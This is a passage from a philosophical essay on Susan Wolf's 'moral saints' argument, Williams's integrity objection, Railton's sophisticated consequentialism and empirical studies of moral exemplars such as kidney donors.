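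Wolf's main objection was that this reading limits how morally good a person can be. If Maya reaches perfection by completing a finite list of duties, then someone who also devotes her whole life to the poor is no morally better than Maya. Wolf thought Jane Austen was as reasonable a model as Mother Teresa, but she found it absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was the morally better person.

Wolf considered two ways of defending the ceiling. The first is to say that altruism is morally good only up to a certain amount, but any such limit looks arbitrary, at least until the altruist is worse off than everyone she helps. The second is to say that morality is about something else, such as a social contract or respect for rational beings, and that altruism is only incidentally connected with it. But then we could no longer see great generosity as a natural extension of ordinary decency.

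This is why the rules that limit Maya's duty to help do not answer Wolf. A theory that removed the ideal as well as the requirement would have to deny that it is morally better for her to give more than she must. That denial is much harder to believe than the claim that she may keep the money.

On another reading of Kant, the imperfect duties to help others and to develop one's own natural and moral powers have no upper limit. Herman (2007) reads him more broadly still, as holding that others' happiness and one's own perfection must somehow be ends of all rational action. If it is virtuous to act on these ends from duty, it seems more virtuous to do so more often, so a Kantian could spend her whole life on them. Such a saint might be allowed to play the cello, since musical skill is one of her natural powers, but her playing would have moral worth only if she played out of reverence for the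 dignity of rational beings. Wolf called this a noble motive, but not the one we expect behind someone's wish to dance like Fred Astaire.

Sharaf, in *The Kantian Non-Moral Saint*, defends Kant on both readings. For example, Wolf objected that Kant's duty of self-mastery would weaken people's attachments, because it requires them to restrain their passions. Sharaf replies that by "passion" Kant meant an inclination so overwhelming that it hides all the others, and that Kant condemned even beneficence when it became a passion. On this interpretation, Kant shares Wolf's worry about any single motive taking over a person.

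Sharaf also argues that perfect duties and circumstances limit the imperfect duties. Maya may not kill herself to donate her organs, for example, and a starving man need not give away his food. These limits would hardly affect Maya, who could spend every evening at the food bank without harming anyone or going hungry. The latitude in Kant's duties is more useful, because it lets a musician decide what to play and how long to practise. But Sharaf also uses this latitude to allow for acts beyond duty. If people can do more than duty requires, and it is morally better when they do, then Sharaf's account still contains Wolf's ideal.

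Sharaf points out that Kant thought natural sympathy accomplishes things that the thought of duty alone would not. Kant's good person can therefore act from love as well as duty. But Sharaf adds that an aspiring artist must turn his desire into a duty to become excellent, whereas Wolf hoped that people would paint and play for reasons other than duty.

### Judging a life from outside morality

These arguments seem to leave moral theorists with a dilemma. A theory must either leave no room for saints, which places an artificial limit on how good people can be, or make room for them and yield an ideal that people have good reason not to adopt. Wolf replied that this is a problem only if we assume that the perfect follower of a sound moral theory must be someone we would wholeheartedly wish to be, an assumption she rejected. A perfect utilitarian or Kantian may be an unappealing person even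 if the theory they follow has no flaw as an account of morality.

She gave up the belief that it is always better to be morally better. Her position is consistent because she was judging from two points of view. From the moral point of view, each of us is one person among others who are equally real and equally deserving of good things. From what Wolf called "the point of view of individual perfection", we ask what kinds of lives are good and what kinds of people it would be good to be. Maya could improve from the first point of view while getting worse from the second.

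Judgments about individual perfection concern which interests it would be good to have, so they are not judgments of self-interest. A Loving Saint may get everything she wants, since all she wants is for others to be happy. Wolf thought that some parents would still have reason to be sorry if their child became one.

Maya's musicianship has some value from the moral point of view, but she is only one person among billions. Her goodness to others also counts for something from the point of view of individual perfection, though her life does not improve in proportion to it. Wolf found no obvious answer to how far it would be good for Maya to act on moral reasons, except that it is not "as much as possible".

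Wolf therefore rejected any single ranking of values with morality or anything else at the top, although she allowed that moral value might be the most important kind. She thought a further theory that told people when to be moral would face the same objections as morality does when treated as a complete guide to life. She accepted that people must sometimes judge without a system, and called this a healthy form of intuitionism.

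Wolf also denied that morality need be an "ever-present filter" for every other value. She was writing about character and deliberation. Her claim would go too far if it were about what people may do, because moral constraints do filter Maya's options. Maya may not sabotage a rival's instrument, however much it would help her career. But a constraint can rule out sabotage without Maya ever thinking of it.

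### Saints who waste time

Robert Adams, in *Saints* (1984), agreed with Wolf that the life she described was grim, but denied that saints such as Francis of Assisi, Gandhi and Mother Teresa live it. Such people have often given offence by being very truthful, and others have left everything to follow them, so they are not bland. Carbonell's *What Moral Saints Look Like* (2009) similarly uses the life of a living person to argue that being a saint is not so bad.

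Adams traced the difference to Wolf's definition of a saint, in which he found three conditions that are not equivalent. Every act of the saint must be as good as possible, the saint must be as morally worthy as a person can be, and a commitment to others' welfare must dominate the saint's life. Suppose Maya takes a half-hour nap when she could have examined her conscience. The nap is not the morally best thing she could have done, but it is far from obvious that a morally better person would have stayed awake.

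Albert Schweitzer, whom many regard as a saint, kept a piano at his mission in Africa. He played it even before he realised that keeping up his skill would help him raise money. He could very likely have spent some of those hours on something morally worthier, but Adams thought this did not disqualify him from sainthood.

Wolf could reply that Schweitzer was therefore not a moral saint in her sense, and Adams would agree. But Schweitzer's example shows that people can admire and imitate a morally extraordinary life without trying to make every hour as good as possible. If Maya's ideal were Schweitzer, she could go to the food bank most evenings and play on the others without falling short of that ideal.

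Adams's own explanation is religious. Wolf's saint sees endless needs and limited means of meeting them, so he never has time for anything unnecessary. Religious saints believe that divine goodness is more than enough to meet every need, so they can spend time on unimportant things. They also share God's interests, and God, as the creator of all human abilities, may care about music for its own sake. Adams saw no reason why Bach could not have been a saint. He granted that a saint would not have painted most of Edvard Munch's pictures, but said that he could admire the art without wishing anyone to be the person who made it.

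Wolf can also give that last reply. If Adams can admire Munch's pictures without wanting anyone he cares about to be like Munch, Wolf can admire Mother Teresa without wanting her own children to be like Mother Teresa.

Adams also distinguished perfect obedience to the laws of morality from maximal devotion to its interests. Wolf's opponents want people to be able to wish for both wholeheartedly. Adams saw nothing in her arguments against perfect obedience, unless the laws make every good deed obligatory. He agreed with her about maximal devotion. He thought that morality, when it concerns only how we treat others, is too narrow to deserve it, and that from a religious point of view such devotion is idolatry. This distinction closely matches the one between moral constraints and a life that morality dominates, and Adams seems right that Wolf's argument applies to the dominated life and not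 to the constraints. If Maya kept every promise and never harmed anyone, she could still be funny, passionate and a superb cellist.

Adams's positive proposal is harder to accept without his faith. If Maya does not believe in God, she sees needs that nobody may ever meet, and she has no assurance that her nap is harmless. Even if she does believe, trusting in God's goodness will not get a mosquito net to someone who needs one. Adams himself doubted that people could easily have a satisfactory morality without devotion to something larger. It is also unclear how much the religious life would differ from one dominated by morality. God's interests may include music, but if Maya played only because God loved music, her devotion would have subsumed her love of the cello much as morality did.

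### A duty to develop one's talents

Another way to make sainthood more attractive is to count more things as moral. Dawes (2015), in *Who wants to be a saint?*, objects that Wolf assumes all our moral duties are duties to other people. If we also have duties to ourselves, they may include cultivating the qualities she calls nonmoral. Maya would then fail morally if she let her talent decline, and the perfectly moral life would include music. On this view, morality can shape everything we do.

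Wolf had considered a similar proposal in 1982, that someone might respond to her argument by returning to Aristotle or Nietzsche and treating creativity or a sense of style as moral virtues. She doubted that any small number of ideals could include all the good ways to live. She also thought that moral judgment properly concerns what people can control and what considerably affects others, and that it would be wrong to blame people for lacking good taste even if we could agree on what it was.

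Her most important reply was that we hope people do some of the most valuable things in life for reasons that are not moral. If Maya practised the cello because she owed it to herself, something would be missing, however many hours she practised. A broader morality would give her a fuller life, but she could still be living it for the sake of being good.

A defender of duties to oneself could answer that people can fulfil a duty without being motivated by it. The parents in Raz's example fulfil their duty to teach their children about music simply because they love listening with them, and Maya might fulfil a duty to develop her talent simply because she loves to play. This answer seems good as long as morality's role is to assess her life, but it is less convincing if the aim is still to be as morally good as possible, because Maya would have to keep checking whether playing was the best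 way to achieve that.

The duty would also have to compete with duties to others. If Maya had to choose between improving her bowing and helping to save a child, a duty to herself would protect her practice only if it sometimes outweighed the duty to help. Adams mentions the view that one's own perfection should sometimes take precedence over the welfare of others. People who hold that view need to explain when it should, which is much the same problem as saying how many gifts Maya may refuse.

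### Can a saint love music?

Hanlim, in *Being Moral Isn't Quite Enough*, argues that saints need nonmoral excellences. It takes persistence to help a starving child who refuses medicine, wit to charm donors, and practical wisdom to run a charity. Wolf told Hanlim in 2020 that an aspiring saint has reason to develop qualities such as courage, but that the conflict lies less in the skills than in people's motives for using them; a fund-raiser, for example, may learn to be funny without caring about comedy.

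Hanlim therefore offers a second argument. A Loving Saint pays close attention to other people, and will notice that one person practises football for thousands of hours and another would not sell a childhood drawing even for a million dollars. She will come to see that people value such things for their own sake. Once she has learned to value them in other people's lives, she will almost inevitably value them in her own.

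Wolf granted in reply that a saint might love art in the right way, but thought she would love it weakly, because she would give up a museum visit whenever the food bank needed the money. Hanlim answers that giving something up does not show that the attachment to it is weak. People can also act for two reasons at once. A man may visit his wife in hospital both because he loves her and because it is right, and the second reason does not weaken the first.

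Hanlim seems right about both points. But when a saint's love of music conflicts with her moral aim, she always puts the moral aim first, and in a world with so much need the two conflict nearly all the time. Maya could love the cello deeply and almost never play it. Contrary to Wolf's fear, she would see its value, but her life would have just as little music in it, and she would feel the loss, as the Rational Saint does.

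Ryan, in *Hip to Be Square*, doubts that such a life need be barren. His saint travels the world, houses the homeless, teaches children to read and tells jokes while treating the sick, which sounds at least as rich as playing the oboe. He also accuses Wolf of attacking a blend of the Loving and the Rational Saint. That is only partly fair, because her general criticisms apply to both and she gives a separate diagnosis of each. Ryan's travelling saint is a better objection, since helping people can clearly be an adventure. But the saint has to go wherever she can do the most good. If that meant forty years of drafting contracts and giving away the salary, she would have to do it, however dull the work was.

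Wolf's case relies heavily on how people react to descriptions of saints. *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* (Arridge, 2025) argues that people's moral intuitions are only as reliable as the people are virtuous, and that philosophers, who are no better than anyone else, should begin from what moral exemplars say. This would make a professor's relief at not being a saint poor evidence about what morality requires, but Wolf was not making a moral judgment. An exemplar may know more than she does about what we owe to the poor without knowing more about whether the Marx Brothers are worth watching. Exemplars would be better witnesses on whether their own lives feel empty, which Wolf largely tried to imagine.

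### When the ideal becomes a requirement

Wolf concluded that any plausible moral theory must allow for supererogation, so that people who are not saints need not be doing wrong. In *Susan Wolf on Supererogation and the Dark Side of Morality*, Grigore (2021) argues that she was not entitled to this conclusion. One objection is that calling an act supererogatory implies that the person who does it is a better human being overall, whereas Wolf's saints lose part of their humanity. In the film *Schindler's List*, Oskar Schindler weeps because he could have saved more people, and nobody would advise him to care less about morality.

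This objection is not very strong. We can think Schindler's rescues were magnificent without thinking the best life consists only of rescues. He was also not a saint in Wolf's sense, since the film shows him as very fond of women, drink and expensive suits.

Grigore's other, more serious objection is that a permission not to do what is morally best needs some moral justification. Wolf's reasons for not being a saint are explicitly nonmoral, and because she rejects any common scale for comparing them with moral reasons, she cannot say that they outweigh those reasons. She does hold that morality itself gives us reason to want people to live lives that are good from outside the moral point of view, but she also says that one person's perfection has only limited moral weight.

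If Singer's strong principle is true, Maya does wrong nearly every time she plays. Wolf's argument might show that these evenings make her life better, but not that they are permissible. Wolf would have to say either that the principle is false or that Maya has good reason to keep doing wrong. To show that Maya may play, Wolf would need something like Scheffler's appeal to the personal point of view or Shiffrin's claim that people may determine the main course of their lives. Wolf's argument is therefore more effective against domination by an ideal than against domination by requirements.

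The two may also be harder to separate than Wolf supposed. Heroes often say they had no choice, while others think they went beyond their duty. Arridge argues that both are right, because what morality requires of a person depends on how virtuous she is. The tenth gift might then be optional for Maya today but obligatory once she becomes more selfless. On Pummer's view, by contrast, the more she has already sacrificed, the easier it is to justify stopping. If Arridge is right, Maya could start pursuing an ideal she was free to ignore and gradually lose her permission to stop. She would then have a reason to ask, before she starts, how good she wants to become.

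## What moral commitment does to personal attachments

Maya could keep her cello and her friends and still have a life dominated by morality, if morality determined her reasons for keeping them. Suppose her oldest friend, Daniel, is in hospital for several months, and she visits him every Sunday. She might go because she wants to see him, or because she has concluded that supporting a sick friend is the best use of the afternoon. The visits could be equally long and cheerful in either case, and no plausible morality forbids them. But Daniel would probably be hurt to learn that she came only for the second reason.

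### Ground projects

Williams called the commitments that give a person reason to go on living "ground projects". As Piper summarises the idea in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project is closely bound up with a person's existence, gives her life meaning, carries her into the future, and may conflict radically with morality. It need not be selfish, since it may be a cause that calls for self-sacrifice or an involvement with one other person. Maya's ground project could be the cello, her relationship with Daniel, or famine relief.

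In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams used this idea against the claim that impartial morality always overrides other considerations. Such a morality might require a man to give up his ground project for the good of the world. But without the project he would have no interest in being in the world, so Williams thought it can become unreasonable to expect him to give it up.

This argument also applies to less demanding moralities. If a gangster lives for his gang, an ordinary ban on murder may require him to give up the only thing he cares about. Perhaps he then has no reason of his own to obey, but he still must not kill anyone. The argument therefore bears on whether it is always rational to do what morality requires. It counts against constraints as much as against an open-ended duty to help, so Williams's objection to utilitarianism needs something more.

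### George and Jim

Williams presented that objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate in print with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. The objection relies on two examples.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

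Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain has chosen them at random, as a warning to protesters. He offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the captain will release the other nineteen, and if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

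A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would think both answers obvious. Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but that neither answer was obvious. He traced the utilitarian's confidence to what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether a death results from Jim's decision or from Pedro's.

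On this view, what George ought to do depends on what other people are planning. He might be right to refuse if the zealous chemist did not exist, but because the chemist does exist, George's opposition to these weapons becomes a reason to spend his working life on them. His convictions count only as one set of satisfactions among many. Williams wrote that this makes a person "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available outcome. He called it an attack on the person's integrity, meaning the unity between what someone cares about most deeply and what he does.

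Williams thought that a consistent utilitarian could not really reply that George's misery in the laboratory also counts. If taking the job is otherwise best, George's bad feelings about it are irrational by utilitarian standards. Williams compared them with the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the mere presence of a harmless minority. A utilitarian who counts that discomfort may have to support expelling the minority. To avoid this, he should ignore any pain that people feel only because they hold views a utilitarian considers irrational, and that includes George's. In any case, George's revulsion expresses his judgment that the work is wrong, and he does not think of it as an unpleasant sensation to weigh against his salary.

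Constraints would spare George this difficulty, because they concern what he does and not what the other chemist will do in his place. But they can also require a person to act against his convictions, so integrity in Williams's sense does not always favour obeying them. If Jim were a doctor who had devoted his life to saving people, an absolute ban on killing would require him to stand by while twenty people died.

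### Loss, wrongdoing and alien motives

Philosophers have disagreed for fifty years about what Williams's complaint was. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, compares several readings, and the example of Maya's Sundays helps show how they differ. Suppose a theory requires her to stop visiting Daniel and work at the food bank. She might complain that she would lose too much, or that it would be wrong to abandon a sick friend. Now suppose the theory requires her to keep visiting, because her visits do more good than anything else she could do on Sundays. She loses nothing and does nothing wrong, but she could still object that the theory is mistaken about why she goes.

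R. M. Hare, Williams's former tutor, thought the examples of George and Jim were meant to show that utilitarianism gives the wrong verdicts. Williams later denied that he was trying to refute utilitarianism by counterexample, and his verdict on Jim supports that denial. The complaint about the size of the loss has the weakness Sobel identified, because the people George or Maya fails to help may lose more.

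Venkatesh thinks the objection is mainly psychological. Someone who accepts utilitarianism must regard her own projects impartially, as having no special claim because they are hers. She must also regard them as dispensable, which means treating giving them up as an option even in ordinary life. If Satan threatened humanity with untold suffering unless Maya dropped Daniel, only a fanatic would refuse. A committed friend can imagine such cases, but in ordinary life she does not treat dropping him as one of her options.

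Venkatesh adds that a person can adopt utilitarianism itself as a project. Her actions would then come from what she cares about most, and Williams could not say the theory had alienated her from them. His complaint therefore has little force against someone like Wolf's Loving Saint, who wants only other people's happiness. It applies to people who also love someone in particular, as most of us do.

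Williams's best-known example, from the 1976 essay, concerns only the complaint about motives. A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. The legal philosopher Charles Fried had said it would be absurd to make him toss a coin, and had looked for a principle to explain why he may prefer her. Williams replied that the wife might hope her husband's thought, fully spelled out, would be that she was his wife. If he also thinks that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife, he has "one thought too many". The principle gives the right answer and requires no sacrifice from him, so Williams's objection is only to its place among his reasons.

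### Stocker's hospital visitor

Michael Stocker made a more general charge in the same year. In his example from *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976), a patient is bored and restless after a long illness when Smith visits him again. The patient thanks him warmly, and Smith replies that he is only doing his duty. The patient takes this for modesty until he realises that Smith means it. Smith came out of duty rather than friendship, and the visit loses much of its worth.

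Stocker argued that modern ethical theories make people choose between acting on what the theory values and having goods such as friendship. Suppose a theory says that friendship is valuable because it increases happiness. If Maya visits Daniel in order to increase happiness, she values him only as someone who can be made happy, and anyone as easy to cheer up would do as well. She then misses the friendship that was supposed to produce the happiness. If she visits because she is fond of him, she has the friendship, but her motive is no longer what her theory says is valuable. Stocker called this split between motives and values "schizophrenia", using the word loosely for a divided mind. He thought that a good life requires a person's motives and values to match.

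He was right about Smith, but the split is less alarming than the word suggests. Maya plays best when she attends to the music and forgets that a successful concert will pay her rent. She still knows why she needs the money, and remembering it afterwards does not spoil the performance. A reason she sets aside causes trouble only if thinking about it again would undermine her motive. She could tell Daniel that she comes because she likes him and that she also thinks friendship is one of the best things in anyone's life, but it would be harder to tell him that she comes because she likes him and has checked that nobody needs her more.

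### Railton's two husbands

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, gives the most detailed consequentialist answer. He describes a model husband, John, who says that people should help one another when they are well placed to do so, that he knows his wife Anne's needs better than anyone else does, and that he is fond of her, so helping her is no burden. Anne might reasonably be hurt, because John seems to view even his own affection from a distance. Railton thinks non-consequentialists can talk like this too, and imagines a woman called Helen, who tells a friend recovering from depression that the friend deserved help after all she had done for Helen.

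Railton then introduces Juan, who, when asked why he does so much for his wife, says, "I love Linda. I even like her." He doesn't mention the wider world until a friend presses him about needier people. He then says that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that those who try to save the world alone tend to burn out.

The difference depends on separating a standard of right action from a method of making decisions. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it would in fact do the most good. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people should try to work out which act that is whenever they make a choice. Someone can accept the standard and reject the method, because calculating often makes things worse. Railton gives the example of a tennis player whose obsession with winning ruins his game. A coach tells him to care more about the play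 itself, and he learns to love it and wins more. He has not deceived himself, even though he would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse.

Juan acts out of love for Linda and not for the sake of the general good, but he would try to live differently if he did not think his life morally defensible. Railton calls a person with this structure of motives a sophisticated consequentialist.

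The condition does not apply to each act separately. Juan and Linda live in different cities and meet every other week. One week she sounds low, and he decides to make an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly, in the sense that he could have done something better, but it may still be right for him to be the kind of man who makes the trip.

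Suppose, to use invented figures, that Juan will do 1,000 units of good in his life if he stays as devoted to his wife as he is. If he also stayed at home and sent Oxfam the fare whenever that would do more good, he would do 1,050. But nobody can be that devoted to his wife and also do this every time. A man detached enough to do it would become cynical and self-centred, and would do only 900 units of good. So Juan should remain as he is, even though he will sometimes knowingly do wrong.

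### Is a conditional love weaker?

Railton rightly denies that a commitment must be unconditional to be genuine. If it had to be, nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, since the two commitments might conflict and at least one would have to give way. Loving someone for her own sake means, in part, having reasons to act for her that do not derive from some further aim, but those reasons need not always outweigh others. And when people fall out of love or leave partners who turn cruel, we do not conclude that their love was never genuine.

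The particular condition that love depends on may matter more than the fact that it is conditional. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton misidentifies the source of the problem. He removes the consequentialist aim from a person's motives but keeps it as a condition on the relationship, and such conditions help distinguish one kind of relationship from another. Suppose an accountant enjoys lunch with a client and never thinks about fees while they eat, but would stop calling if the client changed firms. Most people would hesitate to call the two men friends, even though his enjoyment is real.

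Railton anticipated part of this. In discussing people who seek their own happiness, he wrote that it probably matters what a commitment depends on. He also pointed out that the conditions on Juan's commitment come from his moral character, which may be one of the things Linda loves him for. This is a good defence if the condition is that Juan would leave a marriage that required him to wrong people, since Linda might well admire that.

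But "morally defensible" is ambiguous. Most people consider a marriage defensible if there is nothing wrong with it. A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading whichever available life does the most good, so his marriage is defensible only if no available alternative does more. Suppose a new charity made such good use of money that the detached man's total rose from 900 units to 1,010. Juan would then have reason to become like the detached man if he could, even though neither he nor Linda had changed. Railton could answer that people cannot stop loving someone at will, and would do harm by trying. That is usually true, but it means that Linda's marriage is safe only because Juan cannot easily change.

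Railton also argues that how far consequentialism disrupts people's lives depends on the state of the world. An earthquake may oblige people all over the country to drop what they are doing if nobody has organised disaster relief, but where a good public system exists, amateurs who rush to the scene would mostly get in the way. He concludes that consequentialists should often work for better institutions instead of trying to save the world individually, and that they can find a firm place in practice for freedoms like Scheffler's prerogative. Maya might therefore have more free Sundays in a better-organised world, but in the present one her friendship still depends on how much good she could do without it.

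*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes a different reply, called the subsumption strategy. A utilitarian's concern for the general good can simply consist of concern for each person, rather than concern for an abstract total that people are a means of increasing. She can therefore visit Daniel for his own sake. This removes much of the coldness from Smith's visit. But she ought to care in the same way about the man in the next bed, and the strategy does not explain why she may care more about Daniel.

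### Duty in the background

Kantians have offered another account of how moral people can act from love. Barbara Herman, in "On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty" (1981), and Marcia Baron, in "The Alleged Moral Repugnance of Acting from Duty" (1984), argued that duty need not move a person to act and can instead serve as a limiting condition. On this view, Maya goes to the hospital because she is fond of Daniel. Her sense of duty is only a readiness to stop if going would be wrong, as on Scheffler's account of permissible acts.

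Herman's example shows why affection needs such a limit. Late at night, a sympathetic person sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and wants to help. Sympathy alone would make her an accomplice to a theft. If duty is a limiting condition, she can still help people out of kindness on every other occasion, without first asking whether she may. Baron stressed that this kind of commitment shows in how a person conducts her life over time, so we shouldn't look for it in her thoughts during each visit.

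People can also act from duty when affection fails. Railton notes that people are sometimes too exasperated with a friend to feel any warmth, and that it is then better to do what friendship would have prompted than to do nothing. Smith's visits were chilling because duty was always his only motive. But if, after a quarrel, Maya goes one Sunday only because she promised, Daniel has little to complain of and might even take it as a sign that she values the friendship.

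The husband who saves his wife can have a limiting condition without having an extra thought. He jumps in because she is his wife. If he could reach her only by pushing another passenger off a raft, he would have to ask whether he may, and few people would call that one thought too many. But Williams said that the husband's thought, when "fully spelled out", should contain nothing more than that she is his wife and needs saving, which suggests that he objected even to a silent condition. If so, he went too far, because a wife who hopes that her husband will save her without consulting a principle need not hope that he would drown a stranger to do it.

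### Does integrity itself require more?

Even if duty stays in the background of Maya's thinking, it may require a great deal of her when she does consider it. Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, uses Williams's own appeal to integrity against him. She argues that integrity worth having commits people to extremely demanding obligations in the present state of the world, on any plausible account of what we owe one another, including Williams's. Integrity of that kind takes more than acting on one's convictions, since a person can do that while badly mistaken about her situation. If Maya can think of herself as a kind person only because she avoids reading about children she could save, her life may be coherent, but it lacks this kind of integrity.

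As Venkatesh reports the argument, any plausible theory will sometimes require people to set their commitments aside in an emergency, and extreme poverty has made emergencies common. So utilitarians are not unreasonable when they ask people to set aside their projects to save lives.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats integrity as an excuse, and it is compatible with Williams's account of emergencies. But Ashford's conclusion depends on how closely relieving distant poverty resembles a rescue. In *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, Alan Thomas denies that the comparison between rescuing particular people and helping humanity in general makes morality highly demanding. This is the same dispute as the one about ponds and donations, and the idea of integrity does not settle it.

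Ashford's argument also has little bearing on the complaint about motives. Suppose she is right, and Maya must give up most of her Sundays for people in desperate need. Such a stringent morality might leave Maya little time for Daniel, but on her remaining Sundays she could still visit him simply because she missed him.

### Two conditions on a friendship

Maya might be willing to give up a visit if it would require her to do wrong, or she might be willing to give it up if something else would do more good. She need not think about either condition on the bus to the hospital, but they differ in which circumstances would lead her to give up the visit.

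Visiting Daniel would require her to do wrong only in fairly unusual circumstances. He might ask her to steal drugs for him from the ward, she might have promised the afternoon to someone else, or on the way she might pass someone who had collapsed. On most Sundays nothing like this happens, and Daniel does not have to compete with strangers for her time.

If her visits must also do more good than any alternative, they depend on everything else she could do with the afternoon. The food bank might lose a volunteer, or a charity might find a cheaper way to deliver malaria medicine, and she would have to stay away even though nothing had changed between her and Daniel. With so many unmet needs, she could seldom go. Railton proposes applying the condition to her character as a whole, which would allow many visits that fail it individually. But the friendship would still last only as long as she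 could do no more good by becoming a less devoted friend, and Daniel would have very little influence over whether she could.

The two conditions are equivalent if it is always wrong to do less than the most good one can. A standard consequentialist could therefore agree with Herman and Baron that duty only limits what she does out of love, and still have to leave the ward whenever she could do more good elsewhere. The limiting condition protects Maya's friendship only if her duty to help is limited too. Suppose she has a duty to help at the food bank two evenings a week. If Daniel asks for her on one of those evenings, he may have to wait, but on any other evening she can go to him without first finding out who else might need her.

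## What studies of exceptionally moral people show

Wolf's saints are invented, as are Stocker's hospital visitor and Railton's husbands. But Wolf also predicted that any real person who came close to sainthood would be bland, short of humour and outside interests, and tiring to be around. Philosophers and psychologists have since studied such people, and their findings only partly fit her prediction.

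### Paul Farmer's jokes

Carbonell tested the portrait against the life of Paul Farmer, an American physician who helped to found Partners in Health, a charity that treats very poor patients in Haiti and elsewhere. The journalist Tracy Kidder travelled with Farmer for *Mountains Beyond Mountains* (2003). He describes a man who took no salary, slept at most four hours a night and hiked for hours to see patients in their huts. Farmer also called those patients "the shafted", and said that one of his speeches in Cuba would explain "why life sucks". When a woman paid him with milk in a dirty bottle, he thanked her profusely in Creole, then joked to Kidder that he couldn't wait to drink it.

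Wolf thought that cynical humour involves resignation, but Carbonell replies that it requires only pessimism, and that pessimism can be useful. Farmer, for example, expected his patients to do badly without him, so he fought to treat people public health authorities had given up on.

A single funny saint would refute the claim that saints can't be funny, but Farmer probably wasn't a saint by Wolf's definition. He spent hundreds of dollars that could have gone elsewhere on vitamin shakes for one malnourished man, and he gift-wrapped a six-pack of beer for a homeless alcoholic at Christmas. Carbonell counts this in his favour because it shows that he wasn't obsessed with doing the most good possible. Wolf could agree and add that it was partly why people liked him. Like Schweitzer at his piano, Farmer was extraordinarily good without making every act as good as possible.

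Farmer is a better example of someone whose life was dominated by morality. When Kidder remarked on his schedule, Farmer answered that if he worked less hard, someone would die who didn't have to. He had few hobbies, although he liked action films, and Carbonell suggests that his work supplied others, such as travel and foreign languages. So a person whose life is dominated by morality need not be dull. Farmer's relationships may have suffered, though. Kidder reports that he saw his wife and daughter in Paris only on short visits, and that he thought it a failure of empathy to love his own child more than other people's. Maya's friend Daniel might have thought him a wonderful doctor but found him frustrating as a friend.

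Carbonell thinks saints sound irritating because we imagine people whose passion is for morality itself, whereas Farmer's passion was for curing tuberculosis. Philosophers call a desire to do what is right, whatever that may be, a *de dicto* motive, and a desire for the particular things that are right a *de re* motive. If someone asked Maya about her plans for Saturday, "sorting tins at the food bank" would express the *de re* motive and "something morally good" the *de dicto* one. Carbonell allows that good people may need both, since concern for morality can fill in when direct concern is missing, but she objects to people who have only the *de dicto* kind.

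This explains much of the dislike of goody-goodies, but Maya could care only about hungry people, never think about her own goodness, and still have no evenings free to play the cello.

### People whom others nominate

The psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans for *Some Do Care* (1992). Scholars and religious leaders helped them draw up criteria for a moral exemplar and find people who met those criteria. One interviewee, Suzie Valadez, fed families who lived around a rubbish dump in Ciudad Juárez.

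Most of these people described little inner struggle. They denied that they were brave and seldom thought of what they had given up as a sacrifice, because what they wanted and what they thought right had become almost the same. Many were strikingly cheerful despite poverty or danger. They resemble the Loving Saint more than the Rational Saint, and the studies offer little support for Wolf's suspicion that a pathological fear of damnation drives such people.

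However, Colby and Damon's criteria included a tendency to inspire others and a realistic humility about one's own importance, so a devoted person whom everyone found tedious was unlikely to be nominated. The interviews therefore show that people with great moral commitment can be cheerful, but not how often they are. The study also had no comparison group.

Jeremy Frimer, Lawrence Walker and colleagues published a study in 2011 comparing 25 winners of a Canadian award for exceptional volunteering with 25 people of similar background. Each person gave a long interview about their life and listed personal goals. The researchers coded these for "agency" (the pursuit of achievement and influence) and "communion" (concern for other people). The award winners expressed more of both and were more likely to combine them. Someone who sets out to build the best hospice in the province, for example,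 is both ambitious and caring.

Award-winning volunteers evidently have a self, if having one involves wanting to achieve things. But Wolf's deeper complaint was that the moral aim subsumes a person's other desires, and the same research group's next study partly supports her. In 2012 the group analysed the speeches and interviews of influential twentieth-century figures, whom scholars had rated for moral standing. The highly rated ones, such as Gandhi, tended to treat power and achievement as means to helping others. If Maya's ambition took this form, she would be just as driven, but she would play the cello only when it helped someone. Public speeches are weak evidence of motive, though, since a politician who wants power for its own sake also has reason to talk about service.

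### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Researchers don't have to judge people's characters to identify those who have given a kidney to a stranger. Abigail Marsh, an American psychologist, scanned the brains of 19 such donors for a 2014 study. She found that the right amygdala, a region that helps people recognise others' fear, was about 8 per cent larger in the donors than in 20 people who had not donated. This difference may help explain why they donated, but we can learn little from it about what it is like to know them.

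A larger study from her laboratory is more informative. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 347 altruists with 207 other adults. The altruists had donated a kidney, part of a liver or bone marrow, had risked their lives in a rescue, or had done humanitarian aid work. All participants completed a personality inventory. Some also imagined a list of the hundred people closest to them, then chose repeatedly between keeping a sum of money and giving it up for someone at a particular place on the list.

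Most people give up less for more distant recipients. The researchers modelled the decline as *v = V / (1 + kN)*, where *N* is the recipient's place on the list, *V* is what the person would give up before any discount for distance, *v* is what she gives up after it, and *k* measures how steeply her generosity falls. If *V* is $70 and *k* is 0.06, she would give up $10 for the hundredth person. People who had donated a kidney to a stranger had an estimated *k* about a quarter as large as the comparison group's. In this example, a *k* one quarter as large would raise the amount to $28.

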